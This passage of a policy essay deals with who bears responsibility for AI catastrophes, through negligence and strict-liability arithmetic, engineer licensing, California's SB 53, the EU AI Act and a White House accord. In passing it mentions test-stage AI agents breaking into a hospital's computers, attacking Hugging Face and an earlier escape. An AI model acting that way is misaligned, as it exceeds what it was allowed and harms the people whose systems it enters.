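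Suppose the engineer reports the record and the safety lead stops the test. The chief executive overrules her because a competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the agents then break into a hospital's computers. The engineer has done their duty, and so has the safety lead, at least if she also told the board. The chief executive meets all four conditions for blame. The board shares the blame if it knew and did nothing, or if it gave the safety lead no way to reach it. The regulator is blameless if the company hid the earlier escape.

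If the safety lead never passed on the engineer's report, most of the blame moves to her. But if the chief executive had dismissed the last person who brought him bad news, he should have expected the next one to keep quiet, so he cannot fully excuse himself by saying nobody told him.

The engineer's position is hardest if the safety lead ignores her on Friday afternoon. The ACM's code of ethics suggests that she may have to go outside the company. How much anyone can reasonably demand of her depends on what she would lose by doing so, which depends partly on the law.

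### What a precaution is worth in court

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have been less of a burden than the loss it could be expected to prevent:

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

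Suppose a company could delay a release at a cost of $50 million and so remove the risk of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. If the probability of the disaster is 0.1 percent, then

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

and the company is negligent if it does not delay. If the probability is 0.01 percent, the expected harm is only $10 million and the company may go ahead. The break-even probability is 0.05 percent.

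The two sides would therefore disagree about the probability again in court. The victims' expert might estimate 0.1 percent and the company's expert 0.01 percent, with no record of similar disasters to support either figure. A judge might exclude both estimates as unreliable. Jurors who hear them may favor the higher one because they know the disaster happened, and people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how likely it looked beforehand.

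The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If the delay would have removed only half of the 0.1 percent risk, it would have prevented $50 million of expected harm, the same amount it would have cost. The company's own estimate might be the best evidence, so lawyers have a further reason to discourage staff from making one. Courts could counter this by treating the failure to estimate a serious risk as careless in itself.

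With a shared standard, jurors could ask whether the company ran the tests that other careful developers run, which is easier than choosing between two probabilities. But common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 Hand heard a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies that agreed on a lax standard could not count on it to protect them from liability.

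### Strict liability and its limits

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to people who blast rock or keep wild animals. Victims would still have to prove that the company's model caused the harm, but not that a delay was worth $50 million.

The company would have to make that calculation itself. If its executives put the probability at 0.1 percent, they expect to pay $100 million on average and should delay. If they put it at 0.01 percent, they expect to pay $10 million and will release the model. Executives, rather than courts, would then estimate the probability, and the most optimistic would take the greatest risks. But because the company would bear the loss, they would have a financial reason to get the estimate right.

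That reason weakens when the harm is greater than the company's assets. Suppose the company is worth $20 billion. It cannot pay more than that, so at a probability of 0.1 percent it expects to lose

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

This is less than the $50 million cost of delay, so a company that cares only about money releases the model, even though the expected harm to everyone is $100 million. It would delay only if the probability of disaster were above 0.25 percent. If the disaster killed everyone, no lawsuit could follow, so the expected payment would be zero at any probability. Negligence law has the same two limits because it also relies on payment after the harm.

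Hanson has suggested that governments might require AI companies to buy insurance, so that insurers' money as well as the companies' own could pay for harm. But Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable ones. Suppose one kind of carelessness leads to 1,000 minor break-ins for every $100 billion disaster. If a court added $100 million to the damages for each break-in, the company would be charged for the full expected harm while it could still pay. For this to work, someone must estimate the ratio of minor accidents to disasters, which is another disputed probability. The proposal also cannot help if the first serious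 accident is the catastrophe.

### Licences and oaths

The limits of payment are a strong argument for holding people to account before harm occurs. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. Engineers who build commercial AI products would need standard training and proof of competence. They would have to follow technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihoods for malpractice. The profession would write and enforce the rules itself, because Sharma thinks government lacks the speed and expertise to do it alone.

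Her opening example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built in 2020 to help hospitals deal with COVID-19. Some went from design to use within four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for real patients. Licensing suits this case well, since competent engineers already knew how to avoid the errors. It suits the worst dangers of frontier AI less well, because a disciplinary panel can punish an engineer for departing from accepted practice, and there is no accepted method yet for proving that a very capable agent will stay under control.

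The best argument for licensing is that an engineer who refused a reckless task could stop the work if every qualified replacement were under the same rule. Without that rule, she may think refusing is pointless because a colleague would take her place. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that licensing would let engineers dissent from an order "without having to resign". The rule would have to cover internal experiments as well as finished products, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. It would also need to apply in more than one country, or companies could move the work.

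Professional bodies have conflicts of interest too. Sharma expects the association to both investigate and protect its members, and it may be more comfortable protecting them. She concedes that licensing is "not a quick fix" and that American developers are unlikely to slow down unless competitors abroad do the same.

An oath by itself would add little. McNamara and her colleagues found no significant effect when they reminded developers of the ACM code, and an engineer cannot use "do no harm" to decide what to do about a 0.1 percent chance of harm. Even a surgeon has to harm a patient to operate. Sharma wants the oath to express a loyalty to the public that the licences and penalties would back up. The oath would help create a norm if it made engineers expect one another to refuse certain work, but they would still need rules specifying which work to refuse.

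### Whistleblowers, auditors and broken promises in California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

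Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* argues that this definition turns abstract debates about safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. That is partly true, because the definition is clear about severity. But it puts no number on "material", so Ruth and Lena could still disagree about whether their model's risk counts.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in late amendments. A company that saves $50 million by skipping a promised delay would still save money even if it paid the old maximum, though the publicity may deter it more than the penalty. The penalty also gives companies a reason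 to promise less, because they can't violate a framework that makes no definite commitments.

The attorney general can also sue under other laws. The caption of the complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards misled the public. If he wins on that point, companies will have to treat even voluntary safety statements as promises they can be sued over.

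Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The protection no longer covers contractors, although companies often hire outsiders to test their models. Winshell (2025) concluded in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the changes weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. In the weekend test example, the safety lead is covered, but an engineer who noticed the record while working on something else might not be. Another California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous test may be legal.

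The amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. As a result, people lose some of the chance to learn from near misses before anyone is hurt.

No one outside the company has to check its compliance routinely. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the annual outside audits in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to let enough auditors enter the business. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The news reports and tips depend on employees being willing to talk.

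Defenders see the law as a way of gathering evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, supports letting companies design their own precautions while officials check their claims, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to last. It also acknowledges that California needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

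### The European Union and the White House

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Even at a one-in-ten chance of paying the full fine, its expected penalty would be €60 million, more than the €50 million it might save by skipping a delay.

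An amendment to Europe's AI rules, in effect since July 2026, moved the deadline for many "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is August 2028. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable. But because companies that follow the code of practice set their own risk limits, officials can more easily punish a company for ignoring its limit than for setting a lenient one.

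The six signatories of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in September 2026 to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they set in December. By December 31, each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

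The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor can help write a standard, but she cannot judge whether a company has met it until it is written. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client that can replace her. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself or by requiring companies to change them every few years.

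| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who checks | European Commission | State officials, mostly from companies' reports | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |
| Main weakness | Companies set their own risk limits | No routine outside checks | Nobody can compel compliance |

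These arrangements may change soon. The White House was considering binding rules when the companies signed the Accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). In December 2026 California legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers. Members of Congress from both parties have circulated a draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft, which nobody has formally introduced, could conflict with some of the testing and control requirements California is considering.
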